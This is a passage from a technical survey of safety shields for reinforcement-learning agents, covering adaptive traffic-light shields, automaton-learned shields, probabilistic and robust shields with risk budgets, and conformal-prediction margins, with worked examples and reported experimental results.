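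This shield limits loss of performance but does not enforce a hard safety property. The model penalizes bad outcomes without forbidding any, and a good long-run average is compatible with any finite period of gridlock. The paper's abstract describes an agent that will "strictly adhere" to its requirements, which suggests more than the method provides. *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding*, Deixelberger's 2021 thesis on the same experiments, is clearer and contrasts these "optimal shields" with safety shields. In the simulations, crossing roads never both had green because no available setting allowed it, whereas the farm road shield by Bloem and colleagues enforced that rule itself. Deixelberger's shield model also leaves out the yellow phases, so another component would have to guarantee yellow between two greens.

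Balance is an imperfect stand-in for short waiting times, too. Twenty cars waiting in each direction cost the shield nothing.

### Learning the probabilities and replacing the shield

The software starts with a positive weight α for every possible successor of each state-action pair. After each observed transition, it multiplies all the weights for that pair by a factor λ below 1 and adds 1 to the weight of the successor that occurred. The estimated probability of a successor is its weight divided by the sum of the pair's weights.

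Pranger and colleagues give an example with λ = 0.9 and 162 weights that all start at 1. After one observation, the successor that occurred has weight 1.9 and the other 161 each have weight 0.9. Its estimated probability is 1.9 / (161 × 0.9 + 1.9), or about 0.013, and each of the others has a probability of about 0.006.

The factor λ reduces the weight of older observations. The paper calls it a learning rate, although under the printed rule a higher λ makes the estimate change more slowly. After many observations of one state and action, the weights sum to 1/(1 − λ), which is about 1.43 for the λ = 0.3 used in the experiments, so the latest observation accounts for 70% of the estimate. A safety shield could not rely on this estimate, because a dangerous outcome that occurred once would have an estimated probability of about four in a million after ten harmless observations. A shield with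 a risk threshold would need confidence bounds instead of a point estimate.

Data are also scarce. With a cut-off of 10 on every road, there are 11⁴ × 2 × 2 = 58,564 state-action pairs, but a simulation of 6,000 steps supplies at most 6,000 transitions, so most pairs would keep their initial weights. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest detecting changes from the average queue on each road instead.

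Every t time units, the software builds a new finite model from the current estimates, raises the cut-off of any road whose queue has exceeded it, computes a new shield and deploys it immediately. These computations are fast because the model treats the controller as random. An earlier method by Avni and colleagues treated it as an opponent, and the resulting games took far longer to solve:

| Cut-off on every road | Controller as an opponent | Controller as random |
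|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.06 s |
| 7 | 85 s | 0.10 s |
| 9 | 632 s | 0.16 s |
| 10 | over 900 s | 0.22 s |
| 30 | – | 15.5 s |

Pranger and colleagues report that both methods perform equally well. With the faster method, the shield is less independent of the controller because it relies on estimates of the controller's behavior. Retraining the controller would make those estimates wrong, as would a change in traffic.

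### The traffic simulations

All simulations ran in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with one step per second. The main measure was the total waiting time of all cars over the last 100 steps.

The first scenario has a single junction. Traffic is even for 500 steps, and then 65% of arriving cars use the east-to-west road. The controller alternates between the two directions on a fixed timer, every 20 seconds according to the paper and every 45 according to the thesis. Pranger and colleagues tested this controller without a shield and with shields whose interference cost was 5, 7 or 9. The software recomputed the shields at step 1,000 and every 500 steps after that.

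Without a shield, congestion built up soon after the change. All three shields eventually reduced the waiting time by "orders of magnitude", though the paper shows this only in a plot. The shields with higher interference costs took longer to help. In the end, all three performed equally well and intervened equally often.

The cut-offs explain the slow start. With a cut-off of 4 and 20 cars waiting in the east, the modelled queue stays at 4 after three cars pass, so in the model an override incurs the interference cost without any benefit. In the run with an interference cost of 5, the east road's cut-off rose from 3 to 4 at step 1,000 and by one at each later recomputation, reaching 11 at step 4,500. No cut-off in any of the three runs rose by more than one at a time. The software apparently limits the increase, whereas the paper's definition would raise the cut-off to the longest queue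 observed in a single step.

In the second scenario, a blocked highway in Helsinki sends drivers onto smaller roads from step 1,000 to step 6,000. The software computes a separate shield for each of six junctions, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of junctions. Waiting times again fell by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded lights. The third scenario measures performance by how long buses wait. The shields shortened the buses' waits and lengthened those of other traffic, as intended.

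These results are stronger evidence for using a shield that reacts to queues than for recomputing it. A timer ignores queues, so many simple overrides would improve on it, and the experiments did not include a shield that stayed unchanged from the start. The delayed improvement at high interference costs shows that some updates mattered. Changing λ made only a minor difference, which suggests that the improvement came from the longer cut-offs rather than the learned probabilities. Starting with a cut-off of 15, which takes about one second to compute, might have achieved much of the same effect.

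None of the controllers was a neural network. Deixelberger built an interface for a reinforcement learning agent but left it out of the experiments, and Pranger and colleagues list deep reinforcement learning as future work. Still, an RNN would be hard to model for the same reason as the timer. The timer's next command depends on how long the current phase has lasted, which the state (n, s, e, w, ctr) leaves out. With 20-second phases, the model can at best assume a switch with probability 1/20 in each second. An RNN's next command depends on its hidden state, which the model also leaves out. This kind of shield would therefore time its overrides poorly, and a shield that relied on the same model for safety could fail to prevent an accident.

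### The time between a change and the new shield

Suppose the software recomputes the shield every t seconds, needs m seconds of data to recognise new conditions and takes c seconds to compute the shield. If conditions change slightly less than m seconds before a recomputation, the software has too little data to recognise the change until the next one, t seconds later. The worst delay is therefore about t + m + c, or just over 560 seconds with t = 500, m = 60 and c = 0.2. The delay lengthens traffic queues, which the next shield can clear.

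The simulations effectively set c to zero, because Deixelberger's software pauses the simulation until the model checker finishes. This hardly matters for a single junction, but it would matter for shields like those of Zhu and colleagues. Their new shield for the heavier pendulum took 581 seconds to compute, as long as 11.6 of their 50-second test runs. At the measured rate of 77 failures per 1,000 runs, an unshielded network would fail about 0.9 times on average before the new shield was ready.

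For a hard safety property, even an instant computation may come too late. Take the water tank again, with 93 litres in it and nobody drawing water. An engineer fits the pump that delivers 3 litres per second instead of 2, and the software recomputes the shield every ten seconds:

| Second | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The new pump goes into service | 93 |
| 1 | The controller opens the valve, as the old shield allows | 93 |
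| 2 | The sensors show the higher inflow for the first time | 96 |
| 3 | The valve must stay open | 99 |
| 4 | The tank overflows | 100 |
| 10 | The software starts to recompute the shield | – |

Recomputing the shield at second 2 would not have helped, because by then closing the valve breaks the rule that the valve must keep its setting for three seconds, and leaving it open makes the tank overflow. The correct shield for the new pump forbids opening the valve above 90 litres, and the controller opened it at 93. A shield prepared in advance would save the computing time but not the time it takes to notice the change.

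Recomputation therefore preserves a safety guarantee only if the new shield takes effect while the system is still in the new winning region. The designer can ensure this by making the original shield stricter. In this example, a limit of 90 litres from the start would have been enough, but choosing that limit requires knowing how strong a future pump could be.

### Learning the model from nothing

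Pranger and colleagues know in advance which transitions can occur at a junction and estimate only their probabilities. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model. While the agent trains, their software records its actions and their results, builds an automaton from the records and regularly computes a new shield from it. Unlike the traffic shield, this one enforces a safety specification, to the extent that the automaton is accurate.

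The automaton begins as a tree with one node for each recorded history. A learning algorithm called RPNI then merges nodes whose recorded futures do not contradict each other. Merging lets the shield generalise. If an action led to an accident after one history, the shield can block the same action after another history that appears equivalent.

In the corridor with three cells and a pit, the shield can fail early in training. Suppose the wheels never spin, and the robot has started in cell 1, gone right twice and read "clear" both times. Nothing in the records distinguishes the history "right" from the history "right, right", so RPNI merges them. The resulting automaton predicts that the robot can go right forever. The shield therefore allows a third move to the right, and the records contradict the merger only after the robot has fallen into the pit.

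Leaving the two histories separate would not have prevented the fall. The automaton would then have had no prediction for a third move to the right, and Waga and colleagues treat unknown outcomes as safe because a shield that blocked every untried action would leave the agent unable to explore. As a result, the agent may have to experience an accident, or one that is equivalent in the automaton, before the shield can prevent it.

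Wrong mergers can also block safe actions. After the fall, the robot might go right twice and then left, which puts it in cell 2. If RPNI merged this history with "right, right", the shield would forbid going right, even though it is safe, and the agent could not try the move to disprove the merger. In this case, going left again would reveal the error, because the sensor would read "wall" instead of "clear". Where no other action reveals the difference, the shield may keep blocking the safe action. To reduce such errors, Waga and colleagues merge two nodes only if they share a long enough recorded future. They require longer shared futures when episodes are short, as they often are early in training.

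They prove that the shield is safe once the automaton reproduces every behaviour of the real system. They argue that training reaches this point in the limit, at least for the actions the shield allows, if the agent keeps exploring them in long enough episodes. Their argument doesn't bound the number of accidents before then.

The shield reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven tasks tested, with 30 training runs for each method. For a simulated racing car, the reduction was about 77%. In a small grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The final controllers in that grid world completed 73% of test episodes without undesired behaviour, compared with 80% for those trained without a shield. In a taxi task, the shield raised this share from 57% to 100%. The computations lengthened training by up to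 about two and a half hours. All the controllers were feedforward or convolutional networks, with no recurrent layers.

Waga and colleagues did not test a changing environment, and their method would need modification to handle one. RPNI assumes that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same output, with any randomness recorded as an input. If oil makes the robot slide two cells, it can move right from the start, get the same reading as before, and then fall one move earlier. The old and new records then contradict each other, so no single automaton of this kind can fit both. The software would have to detect the change and discard the old records, and it would lose what it had learned about dangers that still exist.

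### Why convergence needs a fixed shield

The usual convergence argument for a learning agent assumes an MDP that stays the same. A fixed shield does not disturb this assumption, because the environment and the shield together form another fixed MDP. For a pre-shield, the value of taking action a in state x satisfies

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + β Σ P(x′ | x, a) · max Q(x′, a′)

Here r is the reward, β discounts later rewards, the sum runs over the possible next states x′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ that the shield allows in x′. The state x includes any memory the shield has. The Q-learning algorithm converges to the solution of this equation if it stores its values in a finite table, tries every allowed action infinitely often and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate.

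A new shield changes the set of allowed actions and therefore the solution. Suppose an action in state A leads to state B without a reward. In B, going right earns 10 and going left earns 4, and then the episode ends. With β = 0.9, the action in A is worth 9 if the shield allows both moves in B, and 3.6 if it blocks the move to the right. Suppose a learner averages all its samples and has made 10,000 updates under the first shield. After another 10,000 under the second, its estimate would be 6.3, only halfway to the correct value. If the shield keeps switching, the estimate may never be right for either shield. Changing a post-shield also changes P and r, because the same choice by the agent can then lead to a different executed action.

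The argument applies again if the shield stops changing, since convergence depends only on what happens after the last change. The shield of Waga and colleagues could stop changing in a fixed environment. The estimates of Pranger and colleagues keep changing while λ is below 1, as they note. This was harmless in their experiments because the controllers did not learn. With a learning controller, the shield would adapt to the controller's commands while the controller adapted to the shield's overrides, so neither would face a fixed environment.

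The agent stays safe even if its learning never converges to a good policy, provided that every shield in the sequence is correct and takes over in a state from which it can still guarantee safety. The table-based argument does not guarantee convergence for deep networks, including RNNs, even with a fixed shield. A changing shield can still make an RNN harder to train, because the network's memory and training data may contain histories from several shields. Keeping the shield fixed throughout each training phase would avoid some of this, but in a changing environment the shield would stay out of date for longer.

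## Shields when transition probabilities are unknown

When the traffic shield's estimates were wrong, cars waited longer. Errors matter more when a shield uses estimated probabilities to keep accidents rare, so its designer needs to know how far off the estimates may be. Even with exact probabilities, many small risks can add up to a large one.

### A risk limit for each action

A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below a threshold ε. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in every unsafe state, and V₀ is 0 in all other states. The risk of an action is then

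risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In a safe state, Vₕ(s) is the risk of the least risky action, so a program can compute V₁ from V₀, V₂ from V₁, and so on. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* allows only the actions with the lowest risk.

The horizon h is usually finite, such as the length of a mission. An accident that has a small probability at every step becomes certain over unlimited time, so a shield with an infinite horizon would be almost as strict as a worst-case shield.

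*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the method with a drone that flies between buildings while the wind pushes it off course with 5% probability. The horizon is 20 steps. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a threshold of zero, which forced it to take a long detour. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

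The article also illustrates the main weakness of this kind of shield with a chain of four states. In each state, action A is safe, and action B leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. If the agent survives, it moves to the next state. The specification limits the probability of failure over all four steps to 0.1, so the agent can take B at most once.

In the first state, the shield allows B because the agent could take A from then on. If the agent survives, the same calculation applies in the second state, since the risk already taken no longer counts. The shield therefore allows B every time, and an agent that always takes it fails with probability

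1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

In a chain of 100 states, it would almost certainly fail. Dividing the limit by the number of steps does not help, because at 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 per action, the shield would never allow B, even though taking B once is acceptable. The article accepts this weakness because shields that account for past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

### Why remembering past risks is not enough

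A worst-case shield like the drone's makes every controller safe and never interferes with a controller that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any allowed failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield can do both, even if it uses the whole history.

In their example, an agent essentially enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a fatal door, and the failure limit is 0.5. An agent that uses the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is, but an agent that uses it in both always dies.

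When an agent in room 1 chooses the fatal door, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with a controller that may be safe. If it allows the choice, it must block the fatal door in room 2, which interferes with the other safe controller. This dilemma arises because a failure limit applies to all possible runs, but a shield observes only one.

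Heck and colleagues therefore define shields that make assumptions about the other runs. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions in those runs. It adds up the extra risk of each action on the agent's own path, multiplied by the probability of getting that far. In the chain, B adds 0.1 in the first state and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the second. The total would be 0.19, so the shield allows B only once. In the two rooms, however, each fatal door adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit. The shield allows both, so it does not guarantee safety.

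The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous actions everywhere else. It makes every controller safe, but it never allows a fatal door in either room. In the chain, it allows B only in the last state, after the agent has taken A three times. In the experiments, it was as restrictive as a shield that allows only the safest actions.

A saturated shield makes every controller safe and could not leave any additional controller unchanged without losing that guarantee. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the fatal door only in room 1, and another only in room 2. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but for MDPs with cycles the proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm.

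They approximate one from recorded behaviour. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and adds observed choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it. After each addition, it computes the failure probability of the worst controller the shield would allow. If this exceeds the limit, the program discards the addition. The order of additions affects the result. In the two rooms, the shield allows whichever fatal door comes first in the records.

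An online version adds each episode's choices after the episode ends. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee, even if each shield in the sequence were safe. In the two-room example, a shield updated this way would open the fatal door in whichever room the run reaches. Anyone who replaces a probabilistic shield during a run, as software in a changing environment might, has to account for this.

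Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a small corridor, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The table gives results for an agent that ignores safety. Each cell contains the probability of failure, and the brackets give the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

| Model | Limit | No shield | Only safest actions | Limit on each action | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
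| Corridor, 15 states | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power, 797 states | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Drone, 87,000 states | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

In two of these cases, the limit on each action had no effect. On the largest model, it kept the agent within the overall limit and allowed more choices than the online shield, but its construction did not guarantee this.

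The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 queries per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the shield that allows only the safest actions. It also used up to 432 MB of extra memory, while the safest-action shield used at most about 10 MB. In most cases, a shield built from a log needed about 40,000 construction steps to come close to its final permissiveness. A more important limitation is that all of these guarantees require the MDP to be known exactly.

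### A budget for a whole set of probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop that requirement by using a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probabilities for each state and action. An imaginary adversary picks the worst member of the set at every step. The lowest failure probability that the agent can guarantee from a safe state s is then

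β(s) = minₐ max Σ μ(s′) · β(s′)

where the maximum runs over all the probability distributions μ in the set for s and a. In unsafe states, β is 1. The calculation resembles the one for Vₕ, except that it has no fixed horizon and assumes the worst probabilities.

To stop risks from adding up, the shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a new budget v(s′) for every state it might reach. The shield accepts the choice if the expected new budget, under the worst probabilities in the set, is at most the current budget. Each v(s′) must be at least β(s′), so an unsafe state always has a budget of 1.

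Suppose B's risk in the four-state chain is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.15, and the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes B in the first state, its next budget v has to satisfy

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × v ≤ 0.2

so v is at most 0.059. Another B would need 0.15, so the agent must take A, or choose at random and take B with a probability of at most 0.39. If the designer knew the risk to be exactly 0.1, the budget would cover B twice, because the total risk would be 0.19. In this example, not knowing the probability costs the agent one use of B.

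Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts stays within the failure limit, whatever the adversary does. They also prove that the shield accepts every safe policy if β is exact and the shield's model retains enough detail.

The second result does not contradict the impossibility theorem by Heck and colleagues, because the two papers define shields differently. In the second result, the agent divides its budget among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur. In the two-room example, it can assign a budget of 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the other way round. This gives the shield the missing information about the other room. However, the controller has to choose the budgets, and an ordinary network has no output for them.

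In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead set the budgets with a simple rule, which starts from β and adds the same margin to the budget of every next state. In the two-room example, each budget would be 0.5, so the agent could use the fatal door with probability at most 0.5 in either room. This is safe, but it excludes both controllers that always use the fatal door in one room and never in the other. The shield they tested is therefore stricter than the one in their optimality theorem.

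A further theorem bounds the reward the agent loses because the set contains more than the true probabilities. For tasks without discounting, the bound depends on how long a run can take to settle into safety or failure. A conservative formula for that time is N / qᴺ, where N is the number of states in the combined model and q is a minimum transition probability. With N = 10 and q = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹¹ steps. The theorem shows that the loss caused by uncertainty disappears as the set shrinks, but it gives little information about how much data a real task requires.

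### How sampling produces the set

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every state-action pair in a simulator and count the outcomes. For each transition, they compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If each of ψ intervals misses the true value with probability at most τ, all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. In their experiments, they require 95% confidence for the model as a whole.

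Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals but is easier to calculate by hand. For one transition, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin on either side of the observed frequency is

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.043

If the intervals for 1,000 transitions must all be correct at once, each can have at most a 0.00005 probability of missing the true value, and the margin of error grows to 0.073. An observed frequency of 0.05 would then be compatible with true probabilities from 0 to about 0.12.

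Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 attempts without a slip, the Clopper-Pearson interval at 95% confidence still includes slip probabilities up to 0.37%. When the transition graph is unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least some known minimum. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, any other outcome would have a probability below the minimum, so the assumption rules it out.

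The experiments covered two versions of each of three environments. In one, a media player must limit its use of fast downloads. In another, an agent crosses a 15 × 15 grid with bombs and slips on 10% of its moves. In the third, Pac-Man collects coins and avoids a ghost. The shield's model for Pac-Man omits the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, so it has only 4,624 states. The number of samples per state-action pair ranged from 10 to 20,000. At 20,000, the grid's 225 × 5 pairs would require 22.5 million samples.

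Shields based on point estimates often missed the required probability of safety when there were few or a moderate number of samples, while the robust shields met it. The robust shields reduced the agent's reward when there was little data, but with more data the reward approached that of a shield computed from the true MDP. For slippery Pac-Man with the fewest samples, the uncertainty sets were so large that no shield could meet the safety requirement.

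The measured safety rates are weaker evidence than the theorem because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each configuration had only three random seeds. One version of the grid requires safety with a probability of at least 0.99, but a policy that was safe in only 97% of episodes would have a 63% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation.

### Learning the model while acting

A robot that has to learn the transition probabilities in the real world instead of a simulator can cause accidents while it collects data. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the transition graph is known but the probabilities are not. While the agent learns, their program counts the outcomes of the agent's actions. Every 1,000 episodes, it re-estimates the probabilities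 and computes a new shield.

The shield allows an action only if its risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. It does not track past risks, so even perfect estimates would not guarantee a limit on the total risk, which is the same weakness as in the four-state chain.

Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the transition probabilities. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation produces a single value for each probability. The probably approximately correct (PAC) method uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute intervals that, with 90% confidence, all contain the true values. That confidence applies to one estimate of the model, and the intervals would have to be wider to cover a series of estimates. The default method, linearly updating intervals (LUI), starts with a wide interval and narrows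 it as data arrive, giving the starting interval the weight of 5 to 10 observations.

LUI narrows its intervals much faster than PAC, but without a statistical guarantee. Suppose the interval for the probability of a slip initially runs from almost 0 to almost 1, and the agent slips 50 times in 1,000 attempts. One LUI update gives an interval of about 0.0495 to 0.0594, while the PAC interval from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.007 to 0.093. If the true probability is 0.05, the LUI interval would contain it in fewer than half of such experiments.

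Given an interval for an action's risk, a robust shield uses the worst value and an optimistic shield uses the best. If the risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it. The robust shield treats an unfamiliar action much like a known dangerous one. If the shield blocks an action, the agent never collects the data that could show the action to be safe.

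To get around this, the agent ignores the shield and acts at random on 5% of its steps, which will almost certainly happen at least once in an episode of 100 steps. Restricting the random actions to those the shield allowed made little difference to the reward in some environments, but in two of the five it kept the agent from finding better routes. The program therefore reduces accidents during training but cannot rule them out.

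The fallback can also weaken the shield early on. With no data, every action in a state may have a worst case of almost certain failure. All the actions are then within 0.01 of the safest one, so the shield allows them all. Brorholt and colleagues report that the robust shields relied mostly on the fallback until the first update.

### How often to recompute the shield

Brorholt and colleagues ran experiments in five environments and repeated each configuration 100 times. In the first, an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random. In the second, an ant must get past a predator and may slip towards it. In the third, an agent collects rewards on a map with sinkholes. In the fourth, an agent at a crossroads chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip into danger. In the fifth, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

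The table shows how the number of episodes between updates affected the final policy. Each cell gives the average reward, with the probability of an unsafe episode in brackets:

| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 (12.9%) | 14.99 (10.5%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |
| Antlion | −10.74 (9.7%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 6.06 (4.0%) |
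| Sinkholes | 78.71 (5.4%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |
| Crossroads | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) |
| Gravity | −2.32 (0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

More frequent updates made the final policy less safe in three environments and safer only near the gravity well. One likely reason is that a shield computed from little data favours whatever route the agent tried first. Its intervals are narrow on that route and wide elsewhere, so a safer alternative looks worse. Brorholt and colleagues observed this effect in the aircraft task, where the robust shields were not always the safest. Updates also changed the set of allowed actions, and in three environments the agent's reward dropped for a while as it adapted.

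Without a shield, the final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes at the crossroads and 99.2% near the gravity well, despite penalties for violations. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced the rate near the gravity well to 4.5%, about the same as the learned shield, but the agent's reward was 19.86, compared with 8.27 for the learned shield. During training, agents in most environments had about as many violations with learned shields as with shields computed from the true probabilities.

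The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step horizon allowed the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe with a 100-step horizon. Near the gravity well, increasing the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

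### When the probabilities change

Suppose an agent has slipped on 50 of 1,000 attempts at some action, and a slip always causes an accident. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true slip probability between 0.007 and 0.093 with 95% confidence, so a robust shield with a limit of 0.1 allows the action. Then the floor freezes, and the slip probability rises to 0.15. The shield still allows the action because it relies on the old interval, which was correct for the earlier probability but does not contain the new one.

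Brorholt and colleagues keep all observations in one database, so new data would correct the interval only slowly. After 1,000 more attempts, the overall frequency would be about 0.10. The interval, from 0.07 to 0.13, would be narrower than before but still exclude the true value, 0.15. On average, the interval would include 0.15 only after about 4,400 attempts on the frozen floor.

A separate estimate from recent attempts would reveal the change sooner. Its interval would stop overlapping the old one after about 570 attempts, but the agent would have had about 85 accidents by then. Neither paper on learned models includes such a test, and Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume a static environment.

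The approaches differ in what they assume about the probabilities:

| Approach | Guarantee | Assumption about the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each action | No limit on the total risk | Known and fixed |
| Online shield by Heck and colleagues | Total risk stays within the limit | Exactly known and fixed |
| Robust shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Total risk stays within the limit | May vary at every step, but only within the set |
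| Sampling for that shield | Set contains the true values with 95% confidence | Fixed during and after sampling |
| PAC version by Brorholt and colleagues | Intervals contain the true values with 90% confidence, but no limit on the total risk | Fixed throughout |

Of the shields here, only the robust shield tolerates some change in the transition probabilities. Its adversary may choose different probabilities after every history, so the real probabilities may drift as long as they stay within the set. This guarantee is stronger than the one for the controllers of Galesloot and colleagues, which assumes that one environment from a list stays in place for the whole run.

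A designer can use this by widening the set. If the slip probability could rise or fall by up to 0.1 after sampling, extending the interval by 0.1 on each side raises its upper end to 0.193, which covers the frozen floor. With a limit of 0.1, the shield would then block the action even on a dry floor. The assumed change of 0.1 has to come from knowledge of the environment, because samples from a dry floor contain no information about ice.

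None of the three papers reports an experiment with drifting probabilities or a recurrent policy. Brorholt and colleagues used tables of learned values, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained their agents with PPO. The theorems by Heck and colleagues and by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues still cover RNNs, because both define a policy as a function of the whole history, but the shield must be able to read the safety-relevant state.

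With a violation budget, the shield may allow B in a state on one visit and forbid it on another. An RNN would therefore need the remaining budget as an input or have to infer it from its memory. An RNN might also respond to the ice before the shield does, because a run of recent slips can change its hidden state at once. It could then act more cautiously on its own, but the guarantee would still depend on the outdated intervals.

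## Shields that predict with learned dynamics

A shield could also use a robot's recent slips to estimate how slippery the floor is. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that infers the current dynamics from recent movements and predicts where each action would lead. It works for robots with continuous positions and speeds, which have no finite list of transitions to count.

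### Hidden parameters

A hidden parameter is a physical quantity, such as friction or mass, that affects how the environment responds to actions but that the agent cannot observe. In a hidden-parameter MDP, the transition probabilities have the form P(s′ | s, a, φ), where φ stands for all the hidden parameters. The environment draws φ at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout. A hidden-parameter MDP resembles the hidden-model POMDP of Galesloot and colleagues, but φ can take any value in a continuous range.

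Varying parameters can reduce an agent's performance and safety even when it knows their values. Kwon and colleagues trained six existing safe-learning algorithms on a simple simulated robot and gave them the true parameter values. The average return (the total reward per episode) was 16.49 when the parameters varied between episodes, compared with 25.87 when they stayed fixed. The measure of safety violations was 38.4 with varying parameters and 18.0 with fixed ones.

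### Dynamics as a weighted sum

The shield makes its forecasts with a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of k basis functions:

ŝₜ₊₁ = b₁g₁(sₜ, aₜ) + … + bₖgₖ(sₜ, aₜ)

The basis functions g are neural networks that Kwon and colleagues train beforehand on episodes with many values of φ. During operation the networks stay fixed, and the program computes only the weights b that best fit the recent transitions.

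Suppose a model of a cart has two basis functions, the current speed v and the push u, so the predicted next speed is b₁v + b₂u. On a dry floor, the cart goes from speed 2 to 2.3 with a push of 1, and from speed 1 to 1.9 with a push of 2. Only b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.5 fit both observations. The program can now predict that braking with a push of −2 at speed 3 will slow the cart to 1.7.

On ice, the same two pushes might lead to speeds of 2.08 and 1.19. The weights would then be 0.99 and 0.1, and the predicted speed after braking would be 2.77. The weights capture the effect of friction, which the program never computes. With more than two observations, the program chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors.

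The real basis functions have no such simple meaning. Kwon and colleagues used three, trained on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Under unseen parameters, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as two models that received the true parameters. A transformer that inferred the parameters from the same number of observations was less reliable.

The controller also receives the weights as an input, so it can respond to a slippery floor without a recurrent layer. Its action depends only on the current state and the weights, which replace an RNN's hidden state.

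### From a forecast to an action

At each step, the shield proceeds as follows:

1. If the robot is too far from any obstacle to hit one in a single step, the controller's action goes ahead without further checks. The experiments used a distance of 0.275.
2. Otherwise, the controller proposes several candidate actions.
3. The function encoder predicts the positions of the robot and the obstacles after each candidate.
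4. The shield subtracts a margin for prediction errors from each predicted clearance.
5. It chooses at random among the best candidates that still count as safe. If there are none, it takes the candidate with the largest clearance.

The forecast covers only one or two steps because errors build up over longer forecasts. A winning region is computed from what can happen much further ahead. On the drone's map, a one-step forecast would let the drone fly east from 1A to 2A, since neither cell where it could end up is part of the building. But once the drone is in 2A, the wind can force it into the building three moves later.

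### Setting the margin

Conformal prediction sets the margin from the errors the model has already made. If the program has recorded t errors and accepts a miss rate of δ, the margin Γ is the error with rank

⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

counted from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a miss rate of 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error.

The next error brings the total to 100. If every ordering of these errors is equally likely, the newest has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This argument doesn't require an accurate model, but a poor model makes larger errors and so gets a wider margin.

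Suppose the 95th smallest error is 4 cm and the robot has to stay 20 cm away from an obstacle. The forecast may misplace the robot by 4 cm and the obstacle by another 4 cm. The shield therefore requires a predicted clearance of more than 28 cm.

### Just after an abrupt change

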